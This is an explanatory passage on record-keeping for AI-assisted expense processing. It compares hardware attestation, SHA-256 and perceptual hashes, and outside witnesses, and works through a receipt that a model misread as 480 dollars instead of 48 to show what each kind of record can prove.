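Hardware can provide evidence about the software that wrote an entry. In hardware attestation, a chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the hash with a protected key. Someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm that a particular program is running unmodified on a genuine chip.

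Microsoft's researchers consider it essential that cameras and recorders that work offline sign inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that other software can't tamper with. Without this protection, someone who controls a camera may be able to make it sign a picture it never took. Since version 2.3, C2PA has also had signing certificates that show how secure a device is. But a secure camera will still sign a photograph of a doctored paper receipt.

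An expenses firm could run its logging program in an enclave and let the client check which program is running there. The firm then couldn't make the program log a false hash for a picture the program received. But the firm would still control the computer around the enclave, so it could pass the program a different picture or none. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same limit in digital credentials for running software, which authenticate "the container and not the content".

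The protection also assumes that nobody can extract the chip's key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor using about $1,000 worth of equipment. This matters a good deal when the firm that might deceive the client owns the server. Renting the machine from a cloud company would make such an attack harder for the firm, but the client would then have to trust the cloud company.

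### The receipt dispute under four kinds of record

Suppose the restaurant charged 48 dollars, the photograph showed 48, and the model misread it as 480. The employee sent the client a copy of the photograph through a messaging app, which recompressed it. What the firm recorded determines whether anyone can show that the model misread the photograph.

If the log stores only a SHA-256 hash, it is useful only if the employee still has the exact file. If he does, the file matches the entry and shows 48, so the error probably happened after the upload.

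If the log stores only a perceptual hash of the receipt, the client's copy will probably match it, but so will a copy in which someone at the firm has changed 48 to 480. The log can help distinguish the receipt from a hotel bill, but it can't show whether the amount was 48 or 480.

With both hashes, an auditor who has the exact file can still tell which total the firm received. If only the recompressed copy survives, the auditor gets a perceptual match and a SHA-256 mismatch. This suggests that the copy belongs to the right entry and that the exact file is worth looking for. It isn't evidence for 48 over 480, because a recompressed copy and a forged one give the same results.

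If the firm also keeps the original, the auditor can retrieve it by its entry number, check its SHA-256 hash and read the total. The outside witness is there in case the firm has replaced both the photograph and the hash. In the simplest arrangement, an independent upload service gives the employee a signed and dated hash of the file. The model provider's copy of the request would show which picture the firm sent, what else was in the prompt, and what the model answered. If the upload and the request both contain the 48-dollar photograph and the answer is 480, the model or its prompt is at fault. If the upload shows 48 and the request shows 480, someone or something changed the picture in between.

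The table assumes that the firm logged the hashes honestly in the first three cases, because nothing in those records would reveal a false hash.

| Claim | SHA-256 only | Perceptual hash only | Both hashes | Both, with the original and outside witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The firm received this exact file | Yes, if someone still has it | No | Yes, if someone still has it | Yes |
| The firm received some version of this picture | Only if an exact copy survives | Probably, unless someone cropped or rotated the copy | Yes with an exact copy, otherwise probably | Yes |
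| The photograph showed 48 dollars | Only if an exact copy survives | No | Only if an exact copy survives | Yes |
| The model received this picture | No | No | No | Yes, if the provider kept the request |
| Nothing was left out | No | No | No | Only for events that a witness would have recorded |
| The receipt is genuine | No | No | No | No |

The last row matters if the employee doctored the receipt before he uploaded it. The stored original, the hashes and the provider's copy would then all be consistent with 480. They would show that the model and the firm's software were not at fault, but only a record from outside the whole system, such as the restaurant's card-payment records, would reveal the fraud.

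The case in the row above it is also only partly covered. If the employee emailed a corrected photograph to his manager instead of uploading it, neither the upload service nor the model provider would have a record of it.

Keeping the fullest record means the firm loses some of the storage and privacy it hoped to save by logging only fingerprints. It could limit both losses by encrypting the photographs and deleting each one when the client can no longer dispute the bill, rather than after a few weeks. Providers usually keep stored requests for a limited time, so the firm would need to obtain the provider's copy, or at least a signed hash of the request, before the provider deletes it.
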